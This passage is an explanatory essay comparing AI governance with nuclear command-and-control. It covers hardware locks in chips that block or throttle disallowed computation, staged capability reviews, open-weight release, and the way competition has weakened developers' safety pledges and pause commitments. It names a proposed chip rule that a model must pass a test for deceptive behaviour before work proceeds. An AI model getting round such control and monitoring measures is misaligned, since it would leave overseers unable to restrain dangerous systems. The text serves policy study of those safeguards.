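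Anthropic recommends that once models can automate AI research, AI companies should be able to prevent anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on using those models. This is much stricter than the American system for nuclear use, which places no such restraint on the president. But Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

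### Locks in the chips

A lock in the chips would still work if someone stole the weights, as long as the thief had to use those chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests such controls for the most advanced AI development, partly to help states check that others are keeping agreements on military AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that ordinary inspections would not be enough, because inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium but would find no physical trace in a data centre of whether a computation was permitted. The chips would therefore have to check the work as it ran.

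The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which puts an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to block work that breaks agreed rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives one such rule as an example: a model must pass a test for deceptive behaviour before the work is allowed. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) instead proposes slowing a chip's AI work by restricting its use of memory. Whoever controls the limit would then have settings between on and off, which a nuclear lock does not need.

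These are all still proposals, and they would take years to cover most chips. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the full version would require new hardware, while older chips would keep running with limited guarantees or none. The United States took until 1976 to put coded locks on all its tactical nuclear weapons, even though it owned all of them. Foreign buyers might also suspect that AI chips contained a hidden switch that let the seller turn them off, as Pakistani officials did about the weapon locks the United States considered offering their country.

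### Gradual change and easy copying

A nuclear launch is a distinct act that somebody either orders or does not, whereas AI models gain abilities gradually and people gradually come to rely on them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly argues that AI's strategic value is continuous, not "binary". Still, a company can create distinct acts for its leaders to approve, as OpenAI does with its reviews between stages. Schelling explained that the nuclear threshold is also a convention, although everyone can see when a state crosses it.

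Reviews at each stage could still miss slow growth within a stage. Suppose a developer updates a model ten times and each update raises some dangerous ability by 7 percent (an invented figure). No single update looks important, but together they nearly double the ability (1.07^10 ≈ 1.97). Google DeepMind guards against this by comparing a new version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the one just before it. This works if the tests measure the ability that matters.

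Software is also far easier to copy than a bomb. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so its decision is as final as launching a missile, and everyone who downloads the model then decides how to use it. Defenders of the nuclear comparison reply that advanced AI still needs scarce hardware. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, wants countries to govern AI by controlling access to specialized chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that many steps in the supply chain for these chips have only one to three companies able to perform them. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods covered by international nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

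This reply is strong for training, which needs huge and visible data centres, but weaker for a model that already exists, because running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model. AI Frontiers adds that better algorithms can improve performance without more chips.

### Separate deciders and no common threshold

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that tens of firms and countries are developing AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers, each with its own policy. Nuclear-armed states also decide separately, but a government loses little by not using its weapons on an ordinary day, whereas an AI developer that waits may fall behind its rivals.

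This has already weakened the companies' promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The current policy promises a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet show that the risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. If a close rival has weak safeguards, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing but doesn't promise to. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also kept the option of releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

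The best reply is that only a few companies need to agree. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that international rules could focus on the 5 to 10 largest. Each company would still be tempted to save time by supervising its systems less. Chips that enforced a shared rule could reduce that temptation, if anyone builds them. A government could instead combine the work in a single national project, which would end competition among its own companies but not with other countries. It might also leave one political leader to decide alone, which is the problem reformers see with sole nuclear authority.

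Developers don't agree on a threshold either. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all its researchers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI roughly doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of a doubling, computing power and efficiency normally each triple in a year, so effective computing grows 9-fold, and two years' progress in one would make it grow 81-fold. Google DeepMind's comparable level requires a model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost as people. A system that could do all the research at four times the cost of people would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's. Anthropic revised its definition in April and July 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

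OpenAI's handling of Astra in August suggests a way to act without an agreed threshold. The company tightened its controls because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Anthropic similarly recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold instead of passing a fixed list of tests. Both approaches put the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, but each company still judges its own argument. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.
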